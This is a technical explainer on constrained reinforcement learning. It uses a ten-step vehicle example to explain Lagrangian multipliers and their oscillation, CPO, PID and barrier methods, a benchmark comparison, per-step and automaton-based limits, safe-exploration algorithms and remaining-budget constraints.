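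The margin of strict feasibility also limits how large the multiplier can be. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) bounds it by $1/(1-\gamma)$ divided by the margin, so halving the margin doubles the bound. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible total reward when no single reward exceeds 1. In the vehicle example, which has no discounting, the vehicle can earn at most 10 and can stay 3 below its limit by going slow, so the same reasoning gives $\lambda^\star \le 10/3$.

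When the limit is zero, no policy can satisfy the constraint with any margin, because costs are never negative. Strong duality may still hold, as it does for the vehicle, but the difference $J_c(\pi_k) - 0$ is never negative, so the update can never lower the multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0 in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robots that must reach goals among hazards. Earlier work had used a limit of 25. With the limit at 0, the Lagrangian methods became unstable in training and could not reach a reasonable reward.

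The proof also requires the set of policies to contain the averages. If the vehicle can only go fast all the way or slow all the way, its best permitted reward is 0, but the dual minimum is still 3. Paternain and colleagues show that if a neural network can approximate every policy to within $\epsilon$, the gap is at most proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. They concede that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance, and so don't meet this condition. In their test, an agent had to reach a goal without using an unsafe bridge. The gap effectively vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly. It grew when they merged neighbouring states, and with the coarsest merging the agent could not learn a successful policy.

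### Why the policy oscillates

Strong duality gives the right value but not the right policy, because the vehicle is still indifferent at $\lambda = 1$. In this example, the multiplier starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.1$. Before each trip, the vehicle learns the best policy for the current multiplier, and it goes slow when indifferent. The first eleven trips are as follows.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
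|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Total cost | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The multiplier then returns to 0.7 and the cycle repeats. Each policy in the cycle either exceeds the limit by 7 or earns nothing, but the total cost over the ten trips is 30, so the average is exactly the limit of 3. A smaller $\eta$ would keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the vehicle would still switch between the same two policies.

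The average comes out right because the multiplier keeps a running total of the excess. Clipping at zero can only raise the multiplier, so each update satisfies $\eta(J_c(\pi_k) - d) \le \lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k$. Adding up $K$ updates gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} J_c(\pi_k) - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_K - \lambda_0}{\eta K}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. In the example the multiplier never exceeds 1.6, so after 1,000 trips the average cost is at most 0.016 over the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a similar result for long-run averages in tasks that never end. They also show that the reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to $\eta$. Their guarantee doesn't cover stopping the algorithm at some update and using the policy it has reached.

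One way round this is to save every policy and draw one at random for each episode, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters instead doesn't average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give the multiplier to the agent as part of the state. They train one policy for all values of the multiplier and continue updating the multiplier after training, so the deployed agent keeps switching between behaviours. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

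A policy that learns gradually also lags behind the multiplier. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a primal-dual method on the task with two regions, the multiplier passed the switching point after about 382,000 runs and the policy switched after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2017. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), puts the limit inside each policy update. From data gathered under the current policy $\pi_k$, it estimates the reward and cost of nearby policies and solves

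$$\max_\pi\; \hat{J}_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{J}_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .$$

The hats mark estimates. The last condition keeps the new action probabilities close to the old ones, where the estimates are reliable. $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over states, measures the distance between them. CPO still uses multipliers to solve this small problem, but it computes them from scratch at every update, whereas the plain method carries one multiplier forward and adjusts it slightly.

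Suppose the vehicle currently goes fast with probability 0.25 at each step, which gives an expected cost of 2.5, and an update can change this probability by at most 0.1. Without a constraint, the probability would rise to 0.35 and the cost to 3.5. CPO raises the probability only to 0.30, where the cost is 3, and keeps it there.

CPO's guarantee is weaker than this suggests, because the estimates can be wrong. If $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action under the new policy and then following the old one, the worst case is

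$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted excess is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon_c$, which is far too loose to give much assurance of safety. The practical algorithm also approximates the update, and when no nearby policy appears to meet the limit, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

In experiments, CPO did much better than the bound requires. On the simplest tasks, it kept cost almost exactly at the limit. A primal-dual baseline usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. In the four-legged robot's circle task, the baseline roughly complied until around update 350, when the robot learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler agent safe but substantially reduced its reward.

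CPO did worse in later comparisons. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering many robots and tasks, ranked Lagrangian methods safest overall and CPO-based methods next. The CPO-based methods kept reward high by sacrificing safety, particularly in high-dimensional tasks.

### PID control of the multiplier

The other well-known remedy keeps the multiplier and changes how it moves. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, noticed that the plain update is what engineers call integral control, since it responds only to the accumulated excess. The vehicle shows why this oscillates. Let $n$ adjust smoothly in the direction that increases the Lagrangian, and let dots denote rates of change. Ignoring the bounds on $n$ and $\lambda$, we have $\dot{n} = 1 - \lambda$ and $\dot{\lambda} = \eta(n-3)$. Differentiating the first equation and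 substituting the second gives

$$\ddot{n} = -\eta\,(n - 3),$$

which is the equation of a frictionless spring. The cost swings around 3 forever. Now add a term to the multiplier that is proportional to the current excess, $\beta(n-3)$. Its rate of change is $\beta\dot{n}$, so the equation becomes

$$\ddot{n} = -\eta\,(n-3) - \beta\,\dot{n}.$$

The new term acts as friction, and $n$ settles at 3. Stooke and colleagues derive the same effect for general smooth problems, some of which have friction even without this term.

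Their full rule adds a third term. With $\Delta_k$ for the current excess and $I_k$ for the accumulated excess, clipped at zero, the multiplier is

$$\lambda_k = \bigl[K_P \Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\,[J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1})]_+\bigr]_+ .$$

The letters P, I and D stand for proportional, integral and derivative. The derivative term responds to rising cost even when the cost is still below the limit, so it can prevent an overshoot. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the plain method.

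Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot from the plain Lagrangian method in most Safety Gym environments. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation and kept reward high over a wide range of settings. Increasing $K_I$ also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier fluctuate wildly and lowered reward. *Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and a plain Lagrangian baseline, even after substantial tuning.

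*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier using an estimate of the disturbances that affect cost, and treats the plain and PID updates as special cases. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies PID control of the multiplier to a driving task.

### A benchmark comparison from 2026

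The plain multiplier reacts to a violation after it has happened. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, a paper from the AAAI conference, use a penalty that starts to grow before the policy reaches the limit. Write $x = J_c(\pi) - d$, which is negative when there is slack. The penalty, called a barrier, is

$$\varphi_\tau(x) = -\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log(-x) \quad \text{for } x \le -\tfrac{1}{\tau^2},$$

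and continues as a straight line of slope $\tau$ beyond that point. Its slope plays the part of the multiplier. With $\tau = 10$, the slope is 0.02 at a slack of 5, then 1 at a slack of 0.1, and never more than 10.

A barrier removes the vehicle's indifference because the new objective, $n + \tfrac{1}{10}\log(3-n)$, has a single maximum at $n = 2.9$. The vehicle loses 0.1 of reward and has no incentive to swing between extremes. This fits the general result of Yang and colleagues, who bound the loss from the barrier by the number of constraints divided by $\tau$. Their method also restricts the size of each policy update and adds a bonus for exploring near the limit, which adds a further term to the bound.

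They compared it with six other algorithms in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a suite of simulated safety tasks. In the four tasks below, robots had to move forward while keeping to a speed limit. The cost limit, shown in brackets, was half the cost incurred by an agent trained without a constraint. TRPOLag uses the plain multiplier with restricted policy updates. IPO is an earlier barrier method, APPO modifies the Lagrangian to reduce oscillation, EPO adapts its penalties, and CUP and FOCOPS constrain each policy update. Each cell gives the mean return (total reward), then the mean cost, over six runs.

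| Method | Hopper (250) | Walker (333) | Ant (465) | HalfCheetah (450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 1,096 / 247 | 3,138 / 344 | 3,966 / 505 | 3,835 / 476 |
| APPO | 1,150 / 249 | 2,798 / 336 | 3,469 / 460 | 3,373 / 449 |
| CUP | 1,077 / 234 | 2,649 / 293 | 3,569 / 559 | 2,494 / 369 |
| EPO | 1,119 / 218 | 2,672 / 318 | 2,975 / 442 | 2,680 / 429 |
| FOCOPS | 1,152 / 254 | 3,084 / 386 | 3,388 / 443 | 3,111 / 518 |
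| TRPOLag | 1,307 / 259 | 2,785 / 295 | 3,444 / 467 | 3,303 / 515 |
| Proactive method | 1,342 / 239 | 3,572 / 313 | 3,752 / 449 | 3,747 / 432 |

Only the proactive method and EPO kept their mean cost within the limit on all four tasks, and EPO had much lower returns. IPO had higher returns on Ant and HalfCheetah but exceeded the limit on both. The plain multiplier exceeded the limit on three tasks, and its results varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for its mean cost was 515 ± 294, compared with 432 ± 16 for the proactive method.

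These are good results, but they come from the method's own developers, and the comparison included neither CPO nor PID control. The lead over TRPOLag on Hopper is also within the margin of error. The paper's theoretical claim that the method always accumulates less violation than Lagrangian methods, by a gap that grows with training, is too strong. If the vehicle's limit were 10, no policy could violate it, so both methods would accumulate zero violation.

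### What a limit on expected total cost cannot promise

Three policies for the vehicle all have an expected reward of 3 and an expected cost of 3. The first goes fast on steps 1 to 3 and slow afterwards, so every trip costs exactly 3. The second goes fast with probability 0.3 at each step, and about 35% of its trips cost more than 3. The third goes fast all the way on three trips in ten, at a cost of 10 each time, and slow on the rest. Because the expected rewards and costs are the same, the three Lagrangians are equal for every multiplier, and neither the limit nor the training favors the first policy.

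The timing of the cost makes no difference either, so the vehicle could do all its fast driving past a school and still comply. Even a separate multiplier for each step would control only that step's expected cost, so it could not rule out a rare dangerous action.

The mean cost can be far lower than the cost of the worst episodes. On a Safety Gym task with a simulated car, *Saute RL* reports a mean cost of 13.72 per episode for PID control during training. The cost was 48 or more in one episode in ten, and at least 83 in one in a hundred.

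*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) observes that the Lagrangian method often violates constraints during training, because the current multiplier may still lead to an unsafe policy. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. CPO reduces these violations but does not eliminate them. In a Safety Gym test by *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021), CPO and two Lagrangian baselines all took unsafe actions while learning.

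Training with a slightly stricter limit than the real one helps keep the final policy within the real limit. If the vehicle trains with a limit of 2.9, its average cost can exceed that by up to 0.1 and still be within the real limit of 3. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses this method, which requires that some policy can meet the stricter limit, and proves that the policy it returns is close to optimal and has no violation. "No violation" here means that the expected total cost is within the limit, so a single trip can still cost 10.

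## Limits that change with the step or stage of a task

A limit on total cost lets the agent choose when to incur it. A designer who cares about timing can set a separate limit for each step. In the cases below, the designer knows the schedule of limits in advance and the schedule repeats in every episode, so the constraint depends on the step but does not drift.

### Two kinds of limit for a step

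The survey by Wachi and colleagues has two formulations with a limit $\ell_h$ for each step $h$. The first, their Problem 4, applies to the expected cost, and the second, their Problem 7, must hold with certainty:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{in expectation:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \ell_h \quad \text{for every } h,\\
\text{with certainty:}\quad & \mathbb{P}_\pi\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \ell_h\right] = 1 \quad \text{for every } h.
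\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose the last five stretches of the vehicle's ten-step route run past a school. The designer limits the expected cost to 0.6 at each of steps 1 to 5 and to 0 at each of steps 6 to 10. Let $p_h$ be the probability of going fast at step $h$. Going fast has a cost of 1 and going slow has a cost of 0, so the expected cost at step $h$ is $p_h$. The best permitted policy goes fast with probability 0.6 on each of the first five stretches and never past the school, for an expected reward of 3.

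The ten limits sum to 3, so every policy that meets them also meets a limit of 3 on expected total cost. The converse is false. A vehicle that goes fast only at steps 6, 7 and 8 has a total cost of exactly 3 and earns the same reward of 3, but it does all its fast driving past the school.

If the limits must hold with certainty instead of in expectation, the vehicle can never go fast and earns nothing, because going fast always costs 1, which is more than 0.6. If the designer raises the limit on the open stretches to 1, the vehicle can go fast on all five every time, for a reward of 5. When a cost is always either 0 or 1, a limit of 0.6 is useful only as a limit on the probability that the cost is 1.

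These limits on expected cost, like a limit on the expected total, do not determine how often the costly steps occur together. A vehicle also meets the schedule if it goes fast on all five open stretches in 60% of trips and on none of them in the rest.

Limits on single steps can be too strict for some parts of a task. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) considers a walking robot that should keep up a minimum speed. A requirement on average speed over the episode would let the robot alternate between fast and slow, so the paper imposes the minimum in every state the policy visits. It notes that such a requirement may be impossible to meet in some states. For example, a pendulum that starts out hanging down cannot score well until it has swung up. A schedule can solve this by relaxing the requirement during the swing-up phase, if the designer knows how long that phase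 lasts.

A safety limit can also change over the course of training rather than over the steps of an episode. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts training with a looser limit on total cost and tightens it evenly over a set number of epochs (rounds of training). With a starting limit of 6, a final limit of 3 and ten epochs of tightening, the limit would be 4.5 after five epochs and 3 from the tenth onwards. The looser limit is meant to let the agent explore while its cost estimates are still unreliable and could penalise it too heavily. Within any one episode, the limit still doesn't depend on when costs occur, and early in training it permits more cost than the designer ultimately wants.

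### One multiplier for each step

When a problem has several constraints, each can have its own multiplier that responds to that constraint alone, as in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The vehicle's schedule amounts to ten constraints, so it needs ten multipliers $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{10}$. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{h=1}^{10} \bigl[\,p_h - \lambda_h\,(p_h - \ell_h)\,\bigr] = \sum_{h=1}^{10} \bigl[(1-\lambda_h)\,p_h + \lambda_h \ell_h\bigr].$$

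Each step can be solved separately and, as with a single multiplier, the vehicle goes fast if $\lambda_h$ is below 1 and slow if it is above. An open stretch therefore adds $1 - 0.4\lambda_h$ to the dual function when $\lambda_h \le 1$ and $0.6\lambda_h$ when $\lambda_h \ge 1$, with a minimum of 0.6 at $\lambda_h = 1$. A stretch past the school adds $1-\lambda_h$ when $\lambda_h \le 1$ and 0 when $\lambda_h \ge 1$, so every value from 1 upwards gives the minimum. The multipliers that enforce the schedule are exactly 1 at steps 1 to 5 and anything above 1 at steps 6 to 10, because at exactly 1 going fast past the school would score the same as going slow. The minimum of the dual function is $5 \times 0.6 = 3$, which equals the best permitted reward.

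The usual update reaches these values only after some violations. Suppose all the multipliers start at 0, the step size is 0.1, and the vehicle goes slow when the two speeds are equally good. Past the school, each multiplier rises by 0.1 per trip, so the vehicle speeds there on the first ten trips, for a total of 50 fast steps. By trip 11 these multipliers have reached 1, and the vehicle goes slow there from then on because the multiplier for a limit of 0 never falls. On the open stretches, each multiplier rises by 0.04 after a fast trip and falls by 0.06 after a slow one. Each reaches 1 after 25 trips. The vehicle then repeats a cycle of three fast trips and two slow ones, so it meets the limit of 0.6 only on average over the cycle.

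A designer who knows the schedule can avoid the 50 violations by starting the last five multipliers well above 1 or by removing the fast action at those steps.

Algorithms written for total costs can handle such a schedule if their cost functions may vary with the step. Each step $k$ gets its own cost function, which equals $c$ at step $k$ and 0 at all other steps. Its total over the episode is the cost at step $k$, so a limit on that total is a limit on the cost at that step. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses step-dependent costs and one multiplier per constraint, so the vehicle's schedule would fit into it as ten constraints.

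These multipliers change only between episodes. If the vehicle happens to go fast on the first three stretches of a trip, the price of going fast on the fourth is the same as before. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) compares multipliers with virtual queues, which change the price within the episode. In its simplest form, a virtual queue follows

$$Z_{h+1} = \bigl[Z_h + c(s_h,a_h) - \ell_h\bigr]_+ ,$$

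starting from zero. If the vehicle goes fast at step 1, the queue rises to 0.4, and a slow step 2 brings it back to 0. Past the school, where the allowance is 0, each fast step raises the queue by 1 and nothing lowers it. The paper applies queues to several agents whose constraints are coupled, and proves a bound on what the agents consume over part of an episode. Its analysis of multipliers gives no such bound, only one on the expected violation averaged over $K$ episodes, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Queues also trained faster in the paper's experiments. But a queue tracks a running sum, so it makes a costly step expensive afterwards without ruling it out.

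### A clock in the state

A multiplier for each step helps little if the vehicle cannot distinguish the steps. Suppose all ten stretches look alike and the vehicle observes neither its position nor the time. It must then go fast with the same probability on every stretch. The limit of 0 past the school forces that probability to 0, so the best permitted reward drops from 3 to 0.

Adding the step number to the state restores the reward of 3, because the policy $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ can then differ between steps. With few states and actions, the agent can keep a separate table of probabilities for each step. A neural network can instead take the step number as an extra input. If the vehicle already observes its position and always covers one stretch per step, the position identifies the step, so the step number doesn't need to be added.

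Agnihotri and colleagues developed e-COP for episodic problems partly because objectives in such problems can change with time. Each of its limits applies to an episode's total cost, even though e-COP has a separate policy for each step and a separate multiplier for each step and constraint. At step $h$, the algorithm estimates how the total would change if it altered the policy from $h$ onwards, and penalises any excess over $d$. The multiplier update uses the current policy's excess. With exact estimates, this is $J_c(\pi) - d$ at every step, so multipliers that start equal stay equal. Equal multipliers could not by themselves make the vehicle do its fast driving on the open road instead of near the school.

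With a clock in the state, e-COP could enforce the schedule through the ten separate cost functions described above. The penalised problem would then be guaranteed to have the same solutions as the constrained one if the multipliers and a damping factor $\beta$ are large enough. This would not guarantee safety during learning, even with damping, which makes the penalty start before the policy reaches the limit, when the estimated cost is within $\lambda/\beta$ of it. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 10$, for instance, that distance is 0.2.

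### A stage label built from a rule

Tying a constraint to the time step works poorly when the constraint changes after an event that has no fixed time. For example, a hospital robot might have the rule "do not enter the ward until disinfected". It might disinfect itself at step 3 in one run and at step 30 in another. A ban on entering before step 20 would delay the robot needlessly in the first run and let it enter contaminated in the second. The robot needs to know which stage it is in, and it can track this with a finite automaton, a model that is always in one of a few stages and moves between them according to what has just happened.

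The first step is to write the rule precisely. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Wachi and colleagues leave it outside their seven formulations but regard it as a useful way to bring human knowledge into reinforcement learning. The hospital rule reads

$$\neg\,\text{ward}\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\text{disinfected},$$

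where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathsf{W}$ is the weak form of "until". Under the weak form, a robot that never disinfects itself and never enters the ward has kept the rule. The strong form would also require it to disinfect itself eventually, which is a task rather than a prohibition.

The automaton for this formula has three stages. The robot starts as "not disinfected", and the table gives its next stage.

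| Current stage | Reaches the disinfection station | Enters the ward | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disinfected | Disinfected | Violated | Not disinfected |
| Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected | Disinfected |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The second step is to combine the automaton with the original decision problem. Write $q$ for the stage and $F(q,s')$ for the table's entry when the robot in stage $q$ arrives at location $s'$. The new state is the pair $(s,q)$, and its dynamics are

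$$
\tilde{P}\bigl((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\bigr) =
\begin{cases}
P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = F(q,s'),\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

The robot moves around the building as before, and the automaton updates the label as it moves. This combination is called the product of the decision problem and the automaton. The constraint becomes "never be in a pair whose stage is Violated", which is stationary because it has no step index.

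Suppose the building has three locations, with a corridor that connects the station and the ward. There are nine pairs of location and stage. The robot can never be at the station while "not disinfected", because arriving there disinfects it, or in the ward while "not disinfected", because entering the ward in that stage is a violation. That leaves seven pairs. If the episode ends at the first violation, only five remain:

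- corridor, not disinfected
- station, disinfected
- corridor, disinfected
- ward, disinfected
- ward, violated

From the first pair, entering the ward leads directly to the last pair, so a safe policy goes to the station. From "corridor, disinfected", it can enter the ward. A policy that sees only the location cannot tell these two situations apart. If it ever enters the ward from the corridor, it might do so on its first move, before it has been to the station.

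In a 100-step episode, a clock would produce up to 300 pairs of location and step but still would not record whether the robot had disinfected itself. The stage label also lets the robot combine what it learns about the corridor at steps 5 and 50. But more complicated rules need more stages. If disinfection wears off after ten steps, the automaton needs ten versions of "disinfected" to count down. Combining rules can multiply the stages, so five rules with three stages each may need up to $3^5 = 243$ combinations.

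Labels can also reduce the number of multipliers, although this may weaken the constraint. If the vehicle uses one multiplier for the open road and one for the school, each controls only the total cost of its stage. Going fast on the first three open stretches and slow on the next two would meet the stage's total limit of 3 but exceed the per-step limit of 0.6 at three steps. The constraint is not weakened at the school, because a total cost of zero requires a cost of zero at every step.

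### Algorithms that stay safe while learning

The methods described so far try unsafe policies before they find a safe one. Three algorithms avoid this by choosing only actions they can already certify as safe. Each estimates an action's cost from past data, adds a margin for uncertainty in the estimate, and allows the action only if the total is within the limit.

The first is SLUCB-QVI, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021). The limit is a constant $\ell$, but the cost function $c_h$ changes with the step, and the agent has to learn it. A schedule of limits fits this form because a changing limit can be rewritten as a changing cost. The survey lists SLUCB-QVI under expected per-step costs, although the algorithm's main version requires each action's cost to stay within the limit with high probability. The agent must know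 one safe action in every state, and rewards, costs and transition probabilities must be linear in a known list of $q$ features.

Amani and colleagues also assume that the agent can choose actions anywhere between the known safe one and any other, so that it can move away from the safe action gradually. A vehicle with only two speeds does not meet this condition, because even if it knows the slow speed is safe, it can only find out whether the fast one is by trying it. A second version drops the assumption and limits the expected cost of the agent's random choice in each state. The vehicle could then go fast with a small probability and raise that probability as it learns, but the limit would hold only on average.

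The cost of safety appears in the regret, which is the reward lost over $M$ episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. For SLUCB-QVI it is at most of order

$$\kappa\,H^2\sqrt{q^3 M}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2H}{\Delta} + 1,$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\Delta$ is the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the limit and the cost of the known safe action. The square root means that 100 times as many episodes bring only about 10 times as much lost reward, so the average loss per episode shrinks. In a task of ten steps, a gap of 0.6 gives $\kappa \approx 34$ and a gap of 0.1 gives $\kappa = 201$. One strict stage therefore worsens the bound for the whole episode. A limit of 0, like the one past the school, leaves no gap at all, and the guarantee does not apply.

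SLUCB-QVI can check each step separately because it assumes that every state has a safe action. That assumption may not hold if a vehicle needs one step to brake. Suppose the vehicle is allowed to go fast at steps 1 to 5 but not afterwards. If it goes fast at step 5, it will still be moving fast at step 6, and no action at step 6 can prevent the violation. It has to slow down at step 5, even though going fast is still allowed then.

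LSVI-NEW, from Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, handles such cases by working backwards from the end of the episode. It certifies an action at step $h$ only if

- the estimated cost, including the margin for uncertainty, is within the limit for every state the action could lead to, and
- all those states are themselves safe at step $h+1$, meaning that each has at least one certified action.

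In the braking example, the state "moving fast" fails at step 6, so the algorithm rules out going fast at step 5. The agent needs to know in advance which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. It also needs a safe starting policy with known costs and, as in SLUCB-QVI, gradual changes of action. Similar actions must have similar rewards and consequences. The limit is again constant and the cost function varies, although the survey lists LSVI-NEW under limits that vary with the step.

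Shi and colleagues prove that LSVI-NEW respects the constraint at every step of every episode with high probability. Its regret bound has the same order as SLUCB-QVI's, but the gap $\Delta$ also accounts for the uncertain outcome of each action. They also show that every safe algorithm has worst-case regret at least proportional to $H/\Delta^2$. A small gap therefore means high worst-case regret for any method that never breaks the limit while learning.

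Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) proposed the third algorithm, MASE, in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. Here the limit $\ell_h$ itself changes between steps, and the agent learns it only on reaching step $h$. MASE relies on an emergency stop, which returns the agent to the start from any state. If no action passes the test at the next step, the agent uses the emergency stop before acting and receives a penalty for the action that brought it there.

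Suppose the limit is 0.7 on the open road and 0.2 past the school, and the vehicle estimates the cost of going fast at 0.5 and of going slow at 0.1, each with an uncertainty of 0.15. On the open road it can go fast, since $0.5 + 0.15$ is below 0.7. At the school even going slow might exceed the limit, since $0.1 + 0.15$ is above 0.2, so the vehicle stops. Once more data have cut the uncertainty to 0.05, it can drive past slowly. The penalty for a stop is a constant divided by the smallest uncertainty among the available actions, so it is smaller for early stops, which may be needless, than for later ones.

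MASE is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as the uncertainty margins are valid. If the best policy also stays below every limit by some $\zeta > 0$, and the agent has estimated all costs to within $\zeta/2$, a large enough penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. A version with linear-type models has regret of order $H\sqrt{q^3(M-m^\star)}$, counted only from the episode $m^\star$ at which the estimates become this accurate. This bound looks better than those of the other two algorithms, but it leaves out the early episodes, when most of the stops are likely to happen.

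| Algorithm | What changes with the step | What the agent needs beforehand | Order of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLUCB-QVI | Cost function | A safe action in every state | $H^3\sqrt{q^3M}/\Delta$ |
| LSVI-NEW | Cost function | A safe policy and the possible next states | $H^3\sqrt{q^3M}/\Delta$ |
| MASE, linear-type version | Limit | An emergency stop | $H\sqrt{q^3(M-m^\star)}$ after episode $m^\star$ |

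In two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20 on each episode's cost, MASE stayed within the limit in every training episode. CPO and a Lagrangian method broke it repeatedly, even after convergence, and *Saute RL* broke it in some episodes. MASE's final reward was lower than that of the other methods, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to the stops cutting exploration short. Neither this experiment nor their other one, on a grid, tested a schedule set in advance. In Safety Gym the limit at each step was whatever remained of the 20, and on the grid it was constant. With such a schedule, the agent would also need the step or the current limit in its state. Otherwise the same action in the same state would bring a penalty just before the school and none elsewhere.

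### The price of finer limits

A task of 1,000 steps with four kinds of cost needs 4,000 multipliers if each step has its own limits. Each multiplier must also be estimated from little data, because an episode provides only one observation of each step. If the vehicle goes fast on an open stretch with probability 0.6, an estimate of that probability from 100 trips has a standard error of about 0.05. Pooling the five open stretches reduces the error to about 0.02, if the choices are independent. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a step causes a collision once in 1,000 episodes, 100 episodes will most likely contain no collisions at that step.

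The same problem affects the algorithms with guarantees. In SLUCB-QVI, an agent that does not know the cost of its safe action has to measure that cost by repeating the action. With a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 episodes, Amani and colleagues' formula requires between about 590 and 2,360 repetitions for each state and step. A neural network that takes the step number as an input can share data between neighbouring steps, but it may smooth over a sudden change. For example, it might learn to go fast with probability 0.3 at step 6, halfway between the correct values for steps 5 and 6. A stage label makes the boundary explicit, so the network is less likely to blur it.

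All these methods require the agent to know which step or stage it is in. Suppose the vehicle recognises the school from camera images and mistakes it for open road 2% of the time. Its probability of going fast at each step past the school is then $0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.012$. That breaks a limit of 0, and if the errors are independent, about 6% of trips include at least one fast step past the school. Mistaking open road for the school at the same rate reduces the vehicle's reward of 3 by only 0.06. When the stage is uncertain, applying the stricter limit is usually better.

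Errors in an automaton can last longer. If a faulty sensor registers a visit to the station that the hospital robot never made, the label changes to "disinfected" for the rest of the episode. A false alarm rate of 1% per step gives an 18% chance of this within 20 steps. The policy may then satisfy the formula according to the labels while a contaminated robot enters the ward. A second check at the ward door would help more than further training.

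In some tasks, the agent gets no external signal of which stage it is in. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) studies one such task, in which a spacecraft must approach a tumbling object and capture it with robotic arms. One policy has to satisfy every constraint at every step, including during the change from one phase to the next, using noisy estimates of the target's motion and measurements of the spacecraft's own state. During the approach, the base moves and the arms stay still, while during capture the base holds its position and the arms follow a rotating surface and press on it. Mistaking the phase would be dangerous, because the base shouldn't move once the arms are in contact. The paper argues that adding the rewards for the two phases together produces a policy that does both badly.

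## How a fixed total budget becomes a changing limit

Suppose the designer gives the ten-step vehicle a total cost limit of 3 that every trip must meet. This constraint is stationary because it does not change with the step or the trip. But the limit it places on each step depends on what the vehicle has already done on that trip. A vehicle that has gone fast three times may not go fast again, while one that has only gone slow still may.

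### The remaining budget

Write $b_h$ for the part of the limit $d$ that is left just before step $h$. It starts at $d$, and each step subtracts its cost:

$$b_1 = d, \qquad b_{h+1} = b_h - c(s_h,a_h).$$

The limit on the total is then equivalent to a limit on every step:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h) \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c(s_h,a_h) \le b_h \;\text{ for every } h.$$

If each step's cost fits within the budget left by the earlier steps, then the last step's cost does too, so the total is at most $d$. Conversely, if the total is at most $d$ and costs are never negative, the cost up to any step is also at most $d$, so no step costs more than the budget remaining before it. This second half of the argument fails if costs can be negative. For example, a robot that uses 2 units of charge and then regains 1 meets a limit of 1 on net use, but its first step costs more than the budget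 it had.

If cost has a discount factor $\gamma$, the recursion becomes $b_{h+1} = (b_h - c(s_h,a_h))/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 3 grows to about 3.33 after a slow step with zero cost, because later costs count for less.

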